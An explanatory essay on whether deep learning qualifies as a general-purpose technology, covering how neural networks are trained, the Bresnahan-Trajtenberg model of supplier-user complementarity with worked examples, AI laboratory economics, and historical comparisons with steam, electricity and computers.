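# Deep learning as a general-purpose technology: the conditions for its spread across domains

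## What the question means

Deep learning is a way of building computer programs from examples. Programmers set up a many-layered network of simple calculations, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to reduce its error on data. Such programs now recognise speech, translate, write computer code, generate video and predict the shapes of proteins. Economists call a technology general-purpose if most sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it makes its users more productive at inventing. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Since the late 2010s economists have debated whether deep learning is one too. The answer matters for long-run growth, because general-purpose technologies can lift productivity for decades, while the effect of most inventions fades once everyone has them.

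### How deep learning works

The basic unit of a network is an artificial neuron. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

A network with two weights is enough to show how training works. Suppose a courier firm wants to predict journey times and has one record, a trip of 2 kilometres that took 6 minutes. The network multiplies the distance by the first weight, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies that by the second weight. Both weights start at 1, so the prediction is 2 minutes. A loss function measures the error as a single number. With squared error, the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Both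 slopes are −16, so raising either weight slightly lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.025, both weights go from 1 to 1.4, the prediction rises to 3.92 minutes and the loss falls to about 4.3. A second step raises the prediction to 5.72 minutes.

Backpropagation calculates the slopes in a deep network by starting from the error at the output and applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. *Deep Learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) treats it as the core of the method. Models with billions of weights use the same arithmetic but on far more examples, because a network fitted to a single journey gives poor predictions for journeys at rush hour. Developers average the loss over large batches of data, then test the model on examples held back from training.

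Replacing negative numbers with zero lets networks represent very complicated relations. Without this step, the two weights would be equivalent to one, and any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Cybenko, and Hornik and colleagues, proved in 1989 that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) lists both proofs among the foundations of the field. The proofs establish only that suitable weights exist. Gradient descent may not find them, and there may not be enough data to determine them.

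Deep learning became portable across domains because a deep network forms its own features from raw data, such as pixels, during training. Until about 2010, experts in each domain had to write code that converted raw images or sentences into useful features before any learning could start, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson et al., 2021). In an image model, early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A team that moves from X-rays to satellite photographs therefore needs new examples much more than new theory.

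Training from scratch is still expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most users avoid this cost by starting from a model that somebody else has trained. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a developer trains the network on broad data, often with a task that needs no human labelling. Google, for example, trained its language model BERT to fill in words removed from sentences. Users then adapt the model, for example by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on their own examples. Fine-tuning often takes a few hundred to a few thousand examples, according to Dell's *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024). The courier firm could label a thousand customer complaints by cause and fine-tune a language model to sort the rest. With larger models, even fine-tuning may be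 unnecessary. Bommasani and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that users can direct to a new task with a written instruction.

### The three tests

The economic idea goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), who wanted to explain in *General Purpose Technologies* why a few technologies seem to drive whole eras of growth. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in a paper also titled *General Purpose Technologies*, turned the earlier definition into three tests. The technology must spread to most sectors (pervasiveness), get better over time and so keep lowering its users' costs (improvement), and make new products and processes easier to invent and produce (innovation spawning).

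Innovation spawning, in which a technology leads its users to invent things of their own, separates a general-purpose technology from a merely popular one. Electric motors saved factories some energy, but much of the gain came from redesigning the factory, since owners could now place machines where the work required them instead of where belts and shafts could reach. Users' inventions in turn make it worthwhile to improve the motor.

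None of the tests sets a threshold for counting as a general-purpose technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies have each property to some degree. In their own comparison, electricity spread more widely across sectors, while information technology improved faster and led to more innovation. Whether deep learning is a general-purpose technology therefore depends on how far it has each property and what it is compared with.

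*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope to show how inventions can affect productivity in different ways. The light bulb made nearly all indoor work easier, but the gains ended once it had spread. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that good lighting raises output per hour by 2 percent and takes twenty years to reach every workplace. Growth is then about a tenth of a percentage point higher for those twenty years before returning to its old rate, though output per hour stays higher. The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, led to a series of such gains, because each improvement and each redesigned factory started another one. The microscope made research itself more productive, and the paper classes it as an "invention of a method of invention".

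These are simplifications. Baily and colleagues acknowledge that even the bulb led to further innovation, because demand for electric light brought about central power stations. The phrase about methods of invention goes back to a 1925 work by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead. The economist Zvi Griliches applied the idea in 1957 to hybrid corn, a technique for breeding new varieties suited to particular localities. Such a method can be useful in only a few fields. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, give the example of the OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse that changed biomedical research but has no obvious use in aerospace or energy. They argue that deep learning could be both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, because so much research across many fields comes down to classification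 and prediction. They do not extend this argument to all of AI, because they think that robotics has little potential to change how people invent and that work on symbolic systems, which follow hand-written rules, had stalled.

### One method, one architecture or one model

People who call deep learning general may be making any of three claims:

- One learning method works in many domains. Engineers train layered networks by gradient descent everywhere, but may design a different network for each kind of problem.
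- One architecture works in many domains. The same network design serves for text, images or molecules, with separate training for each.
- One trained model works in many domains. A single set of weights handles all of them, perhaps after some adaptation.

Bommasani and colleagues describe a history in which researchers across domains came to share first their learning algorithms, then their architectures and finally the models themselves. Domains can share one of these without sharing the next. When LeCun and colleagues surveyed the field in 2015, the learning method was already shared, but convolutional networks dominated image processing while recurrent networks handled sequences such as text. Most leading general-purpose models now use the transformer, a design that treats its input as a sequence of elements and learns how much each should draw on the others. Yet the *International AI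 Safety Report 2026* lists separate systems for separate jobs, among them AlphaFold 3 for biological molecules, Sora for video and OpenVLA for robots.

The economic question depends only on the claim about method. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg define a general-purpose technology by a generic function that many products depend on. In the nineteenth century that function was continuous rotary motion, which steam engines supplied first and electric motors later, though the two machines have almost nothing in common inside. A loom and a sewing machine could also use different motors. Deep learning's generic function is to turn examples into a program that predicts or generates. If hospitals, banks and weather services each train networks of their own design and invent new services with them, deep learning can pass all three tests even if no single model reads scans, approves loans and forecasts rain.

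One can fairly object that this standard is too loose. If every sector had to develop the principle again from scratch, at its own expense, it would spread slowly, and progress in one sector would do little for the others. The claims about architecture and model therefore matter because they concern the speed and cost of diffusion.

Digital electronics illustrates the benefits of a shared architecture. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg quote an engineering textbook that compares the gears of a mechanical clock, which come in endless sizes, with the flip-flop, a small standard circuit that is the same in a clock and in a computer. A clock built from flip-flops uses more parts than necessary, but the design prevailed because mass production made the standard part so cheap. A common network design could prevail in the same way, even where a specialised one would be somewhat more efficient, because chips,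 software, engineers' skills and each improvement would carry over from one industry to the next.

A shared model would go further, because it would spread the cost of pretraining over all its users and could help fields that have little data of their own. Bommasani and colleagues observed that by 2021 almost all of the best language-processing systems were adapted from a few pretrained models. They also warned that every adapted system may inherit the flaws of the original.

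### What the statistics count

Statistical agencies usually count "AI", a broader category than deep learning. Machine learning is the part of AI that infers its rules from data, and deep learning is the part of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and gives machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples. The US patent office sorts AI patents into eight component technologies. One is expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, and even the machine-learning category includes ordinary regression.

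Baily and colleagues reproduce a history of Amazon's demand forecasting. In 2009 the company used random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and contains no neural network. It adopted neural networks in 2015 and a transformer in 2020. A survey that counts AI users could have included Amazon in both 2009 and 2020 without showing that the technology had changed.

AI and deep learning now overlap heavily. The chatbots, coding assistants and image generators that most people now mean by AI all rest on deep learning, and so do the leading systems for translation and speech recognition. The AI that does not use deep learning is older and less visible, such as credit scores from regression, forecasts from decision trees and rule-based scheduling. The Census question does not separate out these uses, so its results cannot show how much of the total they account for. Changes in the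 figures are more informative than their level. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a review from spring 2026, Baily, Byrne and colleagues note that few adoption measures isolate generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, but that the timing of the recent increases fits the view that it is driving them. The choice of firms to survey can affect the results more than the definition of AI. The same review compares a Census figure of roughly 17 percent of US firms with 88 percent in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, whose respondents come largely from big corporations.

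Other research uses a category that is too narrow. Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, apply the three tests to generative AI and find considerable potential, as Baily and colleagues do. But generative AI excludes the networks that classify medical scans or predict demand. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, are unusual in testing deep learning itself. They identified the deep-learning papers among about 134,000 papers in computer science and machine learning, and found that deep learning had grown rapidly, spread into new subfields and had an impact there. This is good evidence about research but weak evidence about the economy, because researchers can publish on a technique for years before it changes how businesses operate.

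### Four conditions

How far deep learning spreads beyond the fields where it first succeeded depends on four conditions. Each field's data must be put into a format that a network can process, whether they start as sentences, camera images, joint angles or atoms. The field must have enough data, or a substitute such as simulated data or a model pretrained on something else. The system must be cheap and reliable enough for its use, which is a much stricter requirement in surgery than in drafting letters. Finally, users must supply complementary inventions, the new products, processes and ways of organising work that a technology needs before it becomes profitable.

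## How a general-purpose technology and its users drive each other

Better deep learning models give banks and other users more reason to build services on them, and the resulting demand gives developers more reason to improve the models. The standard account of this loop is an economic model that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg circulated in 1992 and published in 1995. It explains how a general-purpose technology can sustain growth for decades and why markets tend to develop one too slowly.

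### What the supplier sells

The model starts from the generic function that a technology performs. Steam engines supplied rotary motion, and semiconductors supply binary logic, the switching between two states that digital calculation relies on. Transistors were used first in hearing aids, then in radios, then in television sets and computers. The makers of these products needed to have nothing in common except that they bought transistors.

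Users can buy deep learning's generic function, turning examples into programs, in more than one form. A hospital that trains its own network on scans pays for chips and computing time, while the method is free in the published literature. A law firm that uses a chatbot pays an AI laboratory for an already trained program. The supplier could therefore be a chipmaker, a cloud company or a laboratory, each with its own price and kind of quality. Most recent economic models of AI supply chains treat the laboratory as the supplier.

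### How each side decides

An application sector is an industry or activity that buys the technology as an input, can earn a return on research of its own, and earns more as the technology improves. It chooses its own technical level, T, to solve

max over T of π(w, z, T) − C(T)

Here w is the price of the technology and z is its quality. The sector's earnings before research costs are π, and C(T) is the cost of reaching level T. For a maker of personal computers, z includes the number of transistors and the clock speed of the microprocessor, and T includes the effective speed of the finished machine. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, give an example from AI, the legal assistant CoCounsel. Lawyers, other experts and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions to fine-tune it. In that case z is the quality of the underlying general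 model, and the questions help raise T.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's central assumption is that the two kinds of invention are complements:

∂²π/∂z∂T > 0

In words, a user gains more from improving its own technology when the technology it buys is better.

The user raises T until the last unit of T earns what it costs, or ∂π/∂T = C′(T). Solving this for T gives the user's reaction function, the best T for each z and w. It slopes upward in z because quality and the user's research are complements, so higher quality raises the return on that research. The supplier earns w − c on each unit sold, where c is the cost of producing the unit, and chooses z to maximise its total earnings minus its research costs. More inventive users buy more and gain more from quality, so the supplier's reaction function slopes upward in T.

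In equilibrium, neither side wants to change its level given what the other has chosen. Because both curves slope upward, they can cross more than once. There may be a low equilibrium, where poor technology gives users little reason to invent and scarce user invention gives producers little reason to improve the technology, and a high one, where the technology is good and users invent a lot.

Complementarity may not always hold for AI. A pretrained model that follows written instructions can make a customer's labelled examples unnecessary, so higher z lowers the value of that part of T. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a general developer and specialists who agree on revenue shares before anyone invests. Some specialists contribute, some free-ride by selling the general model without improving it, and others abstain. In the simplest case, revenue equals final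 performance. If a specialist's cost also depends only on how much performance it adds, a better general model gives it no reason to add more. Complementarity is more plausible for the parts of T that a better model cannot replace, such as access to client files, procedures for checking answers, or a product that customers want. The balance between replacement and complementarity probably differs between sectors, and the loop is weaker where better models mostly replace users' work.

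### A worked example

The functions in this example are invented. An AI laboratory spends z³/3 to develop technology of quality z, which it supplies to n application sectors. Each sector spends T²/2 to reach innovation level T and earns zT. It keeps half of these earnings and gives the rest to the laboratory. This fixed split stands in for the price.

A sector maximises zT/2 − T²/2, which gives T = z/2. The laboratory maximises nzT/2 − z³/3, which gives z² = nT/2. Together these give z = n/4 and T = n/8. A planner who counted everybody's gains would maximise nzT − nT²/2 − z³/3 and choose z = T = n. Total surplus in the table is the combined earnings of all parties after research costs.

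| Case | Quality z | User level T | Total surplus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One sector, market | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.018 |
| One sector, optimum | 1 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Two sectors, market | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.146 |
| Two sectors, optimum | 2 | 2 | 1.333 |

The gap is large because each side responds to the other's cuts by making its own. Suppose the single sector and the laboratory start at the optimum, z = T = 1. The sector keeps only half of what it earns, so it cuts T to 0.5. The laboratory then has a smaller market and cuts z to 0.5, the sector responds by cutting T to 0.25, and the cuts continue until z = 0.25 and T = 0.125. At that point, the market produces about 11 percent of the surplus available at the optimum.

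There is also an equilibrium at z = T = 0, since neither the laboratory nor its potential users have a reason to invest if the other side doesn't. With these functions it is unstable, because even a tiny investment by one side leads both to invest more until they reach the higher equilibrium. It would be harder to escape if each side had to pay a large fixed cost before starting. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's case for underinvestment does not depend on the market being stuck at zero, because they compare the optimum with the best equilibrium the market can reach.

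### Why no single price is enough

An externality is an effect of one party's decision on others that the party neither pays for nor is paid for. The vertical externality runs in both directions between the supplier and each application sector. When a laboratory improves its model, its customers keep part of the gain, and when a customer invents a better product, the laboratory gains from the extra sales. Each side therefore has too little reason to invest.

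Changing the price helps one side at the expense of the other. If the laboratory charges only the cost of serving each request, users have the right incentive to innovate, but nothing is left to pay for research. Any higher price works like a tax on users' inventions. A laboratory that could charge every customer the full value of the service would earn the whole social return on its research, but its customers would gain nothing from inventing. In the one-sector example, if the user keeps a share s, then z = s(1 − s), which never exceeds 0.25, and the best split yields about 12 percent of the optimal surplus. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove the shortfall for any price above unit cost, assuming that the supplier's gain from extra quality is no larger than the total gain to users. They consider this assumption likely, though it need not always hold.

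The accounts of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how far prices can exceed the cost of serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, and computing for research and development cost $9.7 billion. If prices had covered only the cost of serving customers, they would have contributed nothing to that research. About 80 percent of the revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, so the mark-up raises the price they pay for each additional use.

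A fixed subscription with usage priced at cost would remove that deterrent, but it would not settle how to divide the gains. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows this with a model of everyday failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. The laboratory decides how much to spend on safety before it bargains with each customer over the fee, and it may spend too little because customers keep part of the benefit. This happens even though the laboratory's safety data and the customer's own are substitutes, so the vertical externality does not require complementarity. By contrast, competition generally pushes customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, a narrower benchmark than the social optimum that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg use.

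The horizontal externality links application sectors that may never deal with each other. All of them share the quality z, and each new or more inventive sector gives the supplier a reason to raise it. In the example, the arrival of a second sector doubles z, which doubles T in the first sector and quadruples its profit. But the second sector ignores this benefit when it decides how much to invest. *Prospects for an Information-Technology-Led Productivity Surge* describes the same mechanism in computing, where many uses of one technology create a market for further invention in it. In AI, programmers' spending could pay for a model that also serves accountants better, provided the improvement is not specific to code.

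### Large buyers, contracts and mergers

A large early buyer can start or speed up the feedback loop between a technology and its users. In the 1950s and 1960s, the US Defense Department wanted electronic components well beyond what manufacturers could then make. It was willing to pay high prices and took on part of the risk by guaranteeing purchases. Private buyers can also play this role. The Bell System and IBM contributed directly to fundamental advances in microelectronics, and nineteenth-century railways needed better steel for rails and boilers. Other sectors benefited to the extent that they could use the resulting advances.

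Suppose, in the example, that a ministry commits itself to T = 0.125 whatever the quality, while the private sector, the only other one, is still at zero. The laboratory then finds it worthwhile to reach z = 0.25. The private sector responds, the laboratory improves again, and they settle at about z = 0.40, with T = 0.20 in the private sector. A temporary buyer can have a permanent effect, because if the ministry later leaves, quality falls back to 0.25 instead of zero.

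Anthropic has had large buyers but fewer guarantees. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that two unnamed customers each supplied about 12 percent of its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Some investors have guessed that they are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Many of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. Such customers add to demand without taking on the risk that the Defense Department accepted.

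The laboratory and a customer could instead sign a binding contract that fixes both z and T. In the two-sector example, a contract with one sector that maximises the signatories' joint profit raises z from 0.5 to 1.25 and that sector's T from 0.25 to 1.25. The other sector's T rises to 0.625 and its profit grows about sixfold, at no cost to itself. Every sector would therefore prefer another to sign, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect too few contracts. Such contracts are also hard to enforce, because a court cannot easily judge whether a laboratory has delivered the promised quality.

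Actual contracts are usually simpler. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers businesses lower usage prices in return for multi-year minimum spending. These deals reduce both the markup and the uncertainty about demand, but they do not commit the customer to invent anything. They are also small compared with Anthropic's own obligations. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, while its October prospectus listed at least $475 billion of future computing purchases.

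When a supplier and its users can predict each other's progress, they can coordinate partly without a contract. In a second version of their model, Bresnahan and Trajtenberg let the supplier and its users take turns inventing, and both reach higher levels of technology when each can foresee the other's next step. Computer makers of the early 1990s knew roughly when Intel's next microprocessor would arrive and how fast it would be, so they could design part of the next computer in advance. AI customers may find this harder, because a company planning a product for next year must design it around a model it has never tried. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, notes that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Buyers evidently move quickly to better models, which is consistent with demand that rises with quality, but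 we can't tell from this figure whether they also invent more.

When a laboratory and a customer merge, the customer no longer pays the laboratory, and one owner takes the gains on both sides into account. But in the main case studied by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, the merged firm uses only its own model, even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises total welfare when experience with one model makes further work on it much cheaper, but can lower it when that effect is weak. Owning one customer also doesn't make the laboratory take the gains of its other customers into account.

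Subsidies can backfire for a related reason. Under some conditions in Xu and colleagues' model, a small subsidy for customers' use leads the laboratory to raise its fee by more than the subsidy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had warned against judging support for semiconductor makers in isolation, since a policy that raises the supplier's return also changes the return on its users' inventions.

### Where the model stops

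Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume a single supplier. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) predicted something close to this for the most advanced AI, with only a few developers, because one model can serve many industries and spread its costs across them. A single supplier makes coordination easier, but it can also hold everybody back. Bresnahan and Yin (2011), in *Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks*, examine cases in which one firm controls the shared technology and barriers to entry keep users from moving to a better alternative. Cursor and GitHub Copilot, by contrast, let their users choose among several laboratories' models. This competition pushes prices towards cost, which encourages users to invent. It leaves each laboratory with less of the gain from better quality, but a laboratory that falls behind may lose all its customers. Bresnahan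 and Trajtenberg's model has only one supplier, so it cannot be used to tell which of these effects is larger.

The model also leaves out competition within each application sector, because it assumes that a sector's earnings rise and fall with its benefit to society. But Qian and colleagues show that when two firms sell products built on the same laboratory's AI model, tougher price competition can reduce what each earns from fine-tuning, and so lower the quality of both products.

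The analysis is also a partial equilibrium one, meaning that it covers the technology and its users but not how wages, interest rates and other prices adjust across the economy. For example, if laboratories and their customers compete for the same engineers and electricity, growth on one side raises costs on the other. The model can explain why invention falls short of the optimum, but without these adjustments it cannot predict how much deep learning will add to national output.

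The model above leaves out data and learning from use. Xu and colleagues add one form of learning: a customer's earlier use, α, divides the later cost of adapting the same AI model by 1 + kα. With k = 0.5 and α = 2, the cost halves. When k is large enough, the laboratory may charge a low price at first to build up this experience, which encourages early invention but also makes it harder for the customer to leave. Their model holds the quality of the laboratory's product fixed, so neither model covers a laboratory that trains its next system on customers' data, where use in one sector could directly improve the technology for all the others.

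## How steam, electricity and computers spread

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model explains why advances in a technology and in its uses can reinforce each other, but not how long this takes. Economists study the timing through history, mostly that of steam in Britain, electricity in American factories and computers in the United States. In all three cases, decades passed between the first useful machines and a clear rise in productivity, though the causes of the delay differed.

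### Steam

James Watt patented an improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not catch up with water as a source of power in Britain until about 1830. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) measures its spread by installed horsepower. Britain had 35,000 horsepower of steam in 1800, 160,000 in 1830, about 2 million in 1870 and 9.7 million in 1907. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills had almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms and most services had hardly any.

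Cost was the main obstacle to the spread of steam. Watt's engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal, while water wheels stayed competitive for many jobs. For a textile mill near cheap coal, one horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910, mainly because of high-pressure engines. Cornish tin mines had used these engines early in the century because coal was very expensive there, but textile mills could not use them economically until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. Engines before Watt's burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that took a Watt engine 12.5 pounds, a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century 5 pounds, and an engine of the early twentieth century 2 pounds.

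Steam also let manufacturers choose where to build factories. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg note in *A General Purpose Technology at Work* that American water power was cheap and abundant but confined manufacturing to places with the right terrain and climate.

Crafts uses growth accounting to estimate steam's effect on the economy. This method divides growth in output per worker between increases in capital per worker and increases in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Between 1870 and 1910, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year, and steam engines earned about 2.2 percent of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about 0.09 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. Steam power also became cheaper. At constant prices, each horsepower cost £3.90 less a year in 1910 than in 1870.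 Across 9.7 million horsepower, that saved 1.8 percent of national income, which adds about 0.05 points a year when spread over the forty years.

Steam contributed little to growth in output per worker during the classic decades of the industrial revolution. Even with railways included, it added only 0.02 percentage points a year between 1800 and 1830, then 0.20 in 1830–50, a peak of 0.38 in 1850–70, and 0.21 in 1870–1910. Crafts puts the lag after Watt at about 80 years in this paper and about a hundred in the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), and the 1850–70 peak is consistent with both. These estimates leave out spillovers, such as the gains to firms from clustering in industrial cities, but Crafts expects that most of those also came after 1850.

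### Electricity

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, and electricity probably first drove machinery in an American factory the next year. Electricity spread slowly at first. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reproduces figures from the economic historian Paul David showing that only 3 percent of homes had electric light at the turn of the century. Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put the share at over 80 percent by 1930.

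*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains how factories distributed power before electricity. A steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room could stop. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when this did not suit the order of the work.

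The first factories to electrify kept all of this and put a motor where the engine had been. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so that a department could run or stop on its own. Unit drive, which gave every machine its own motor, became the most common method only around the 1920s. It let owners arrange machines in the order of production, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and enlarge one department without disturbing the others.

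Energy savings were a minor part of the benefit of electric drive. Fuel or purchased electricity made up 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, and group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, so the saving was less than 1 percent of total costs. Manufacturers often reported that electric drive raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Engineers collected these reports at technical meetings, where enthusiasts were probably over-represented, but even a much smaller gain would have outweighed the saving in fuel.

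Unit drive took so long partly because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines, and cheap electricity was not yet widely available. In 1909 factories still generated their own current for 64 percent of their motor capacity. David and Wright (2003) add in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* that many older factories still worked well enough that replacing them did not pay. These obstacles eased after about 1914, as large regional power stations lowered the real price of electricity and the investment boom of the 1920s financed new single-storey factories.

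Annual growth in total factor productivity in American manufacturing then jumped from 0.2 percent between 1909 and 1919 to 5.3 percent between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which points to a common cause, and capital became more productive where electrification went furthest. David and Wright attribute the acceleration to changes in the labor market as well as to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer, which suited electrified plants that were vulnerable to disruption.

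### Computers

Businesses were using large computers by the 1950s, and Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US total factor productivity growth fell from 1.45 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 percent a year between 1966 and 1989.

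Economists offered three explanations for Solow's paradox: the statistics missed the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the gains would come only after a long transition. David preferred the third. His earlier essay, *Computer and Dynamo*, compares the computer with the dynamo. In 1900, eighteen years after Edison's station opened, electricity still supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery. Anyone who had judged electricity by that year's productivity statistics would not have foreseen the boom of the 1920s. David argues that such a transition can also lead to mismeasurement and overselling, because new products are hard to measure and early enthusiasts overlook the obstacles.

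A simpler answer is that there were too few computers to matter much. Daniel Sichel estimated that hardware and software added about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth between 1987 and 1993. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, argues that the real puzzle is why economists expected more so soon. He uses a broader measure from Oliner and Sichel, which also includes telecommunications equipment and the productivity of the industries making all these goods. By this measure, information technology contributed 0.68 points a year between 1974 and 1990, which was half of all growth in output per hour and more than steam contributed at its peak. Adjustments for the quality of computers inflate the difference by a little under 0.2 points, which is not enough to reverse the comparison. David replies that the small stock of computers cannot explain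 why productivity growth collapsed in the rest of the economy. That seems right, but the collapse may have had causes unrelated to computers.

The surge came in the second half of the 1990s, with growth in US output per hour rising from 1.54 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001. Information technology's contribution rose from 0.87 to 1.79 percentage points, enough to account for the entire acceleration. More than half of that increase came from businesses buying more equipment, and the rest from higher productivity in the industries that made it. Total factor productivity growth in the rest of the economy slowed from 0.61 to 0.47 percentage points. If computers had followed the dynamo's pattern closely, the sectors that used them should have shown large gains as they reorganised. These figures therefore support David's claim that there was a delay more than his explanation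 for it.

The surge in US productivity growth that began in 1995 lasted about a decade. Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, puts growth in output per hour at 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3 percent from 2005 to 2015. The fastest phase of factory electrification also lasted no more than about a decade. Manufacturing productivity growth fell back to just under 2 percent a year after 1929, although the Depression complicates the comparison.

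Computers also had to become much cheaper. The price of a kilobit of memory fell from over four dollars in the early 1970s to less than a cent by about 1990. IBM's dominance was a further obstacle in business computing, because direct rivals could not break into the mainframe market. Bresnahan and Yin describe how makers of minicomputers and workstations first served customers for whom mainframes were unsuitable. These makers eventually improved their machines enough to compete for IBM's customers, which set off a new spurt of growth.

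### Electrification and information technology compared

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electricity and information technology eras to when each technology reached a 1 percent share in the median industry. Electricity reached 1 percent of that industry's horsepower in 1894, and information technology reached 1 percent of its capital stock in 1971. An era ends when adoption levels off, which happened to electricity around 1930 but had not yet happened to information technology when they wrote in 2005.

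Electricity spread faster and more evenly than information technology. Its adoption in manufacturing stopped accelerating after about 11 years, compared with about 26 years for information technology. Manufacturing industries electrified at about the same time as each other, but computer adoption varied more between sectors. By 1975, computers and software already made up more than 5 percent of capital in six of the 62 sectors studied, while some other sectors adopted little until after 1985. Households, however, took up personal computers about as quickly as they had taken up electricity. Nearly 70 percent of homes had an electrical connection by 1929.

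Information technology improved faster than electricity, most clearly in price. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, a decline of roughly 2 percent a year. Computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960, or roughly 21 percent a year. Patents and trademarks per person rose sharply in both eras, but more so in the computer era.

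Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that a technology can spread more slowly when its price falls faster, because a buyer who expects a $1,000 computer to cost $790 next year has a reason to wait. Having to learn to use a computer was probably another barrier.

Both comparisons are inexact. Information technology's share of all capital cannot approach 100 percent, as a share of horsepower can, because total capital includes buildings and vehicles. The finding that information technology spread more slowly therefore depends more on the shape of the adoption curves than on their height. The price comparison favors computers because the computer price index adjusts for improvements in the machines, while the price of a kilowatt-hour does not reflect improvements in motors.

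### Objections to the category

Economists built the theory of general-purpose technologies largely around these three histories, so it is not surprising that the theory fits them. The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the three technologies have enough in common to form a category. He also argues that generality is a poor guide to importance, since the cotton gin had large effects although it did only one job, and the felt-tip pen has made little difference despite its many uses.

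Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply with a stricter definition. Besides meeting the three usual tests, a general-purpose technology must have no close substitutes. It must also complement both its supporting technologies and wider economic and social changes. The felt-tip pen fails because other pens can replace it. The cotton gin can be important without being a general-purpose technology. They defend grouping different technologies together by pointing out that economists usefully classify very different companies as monopolies.

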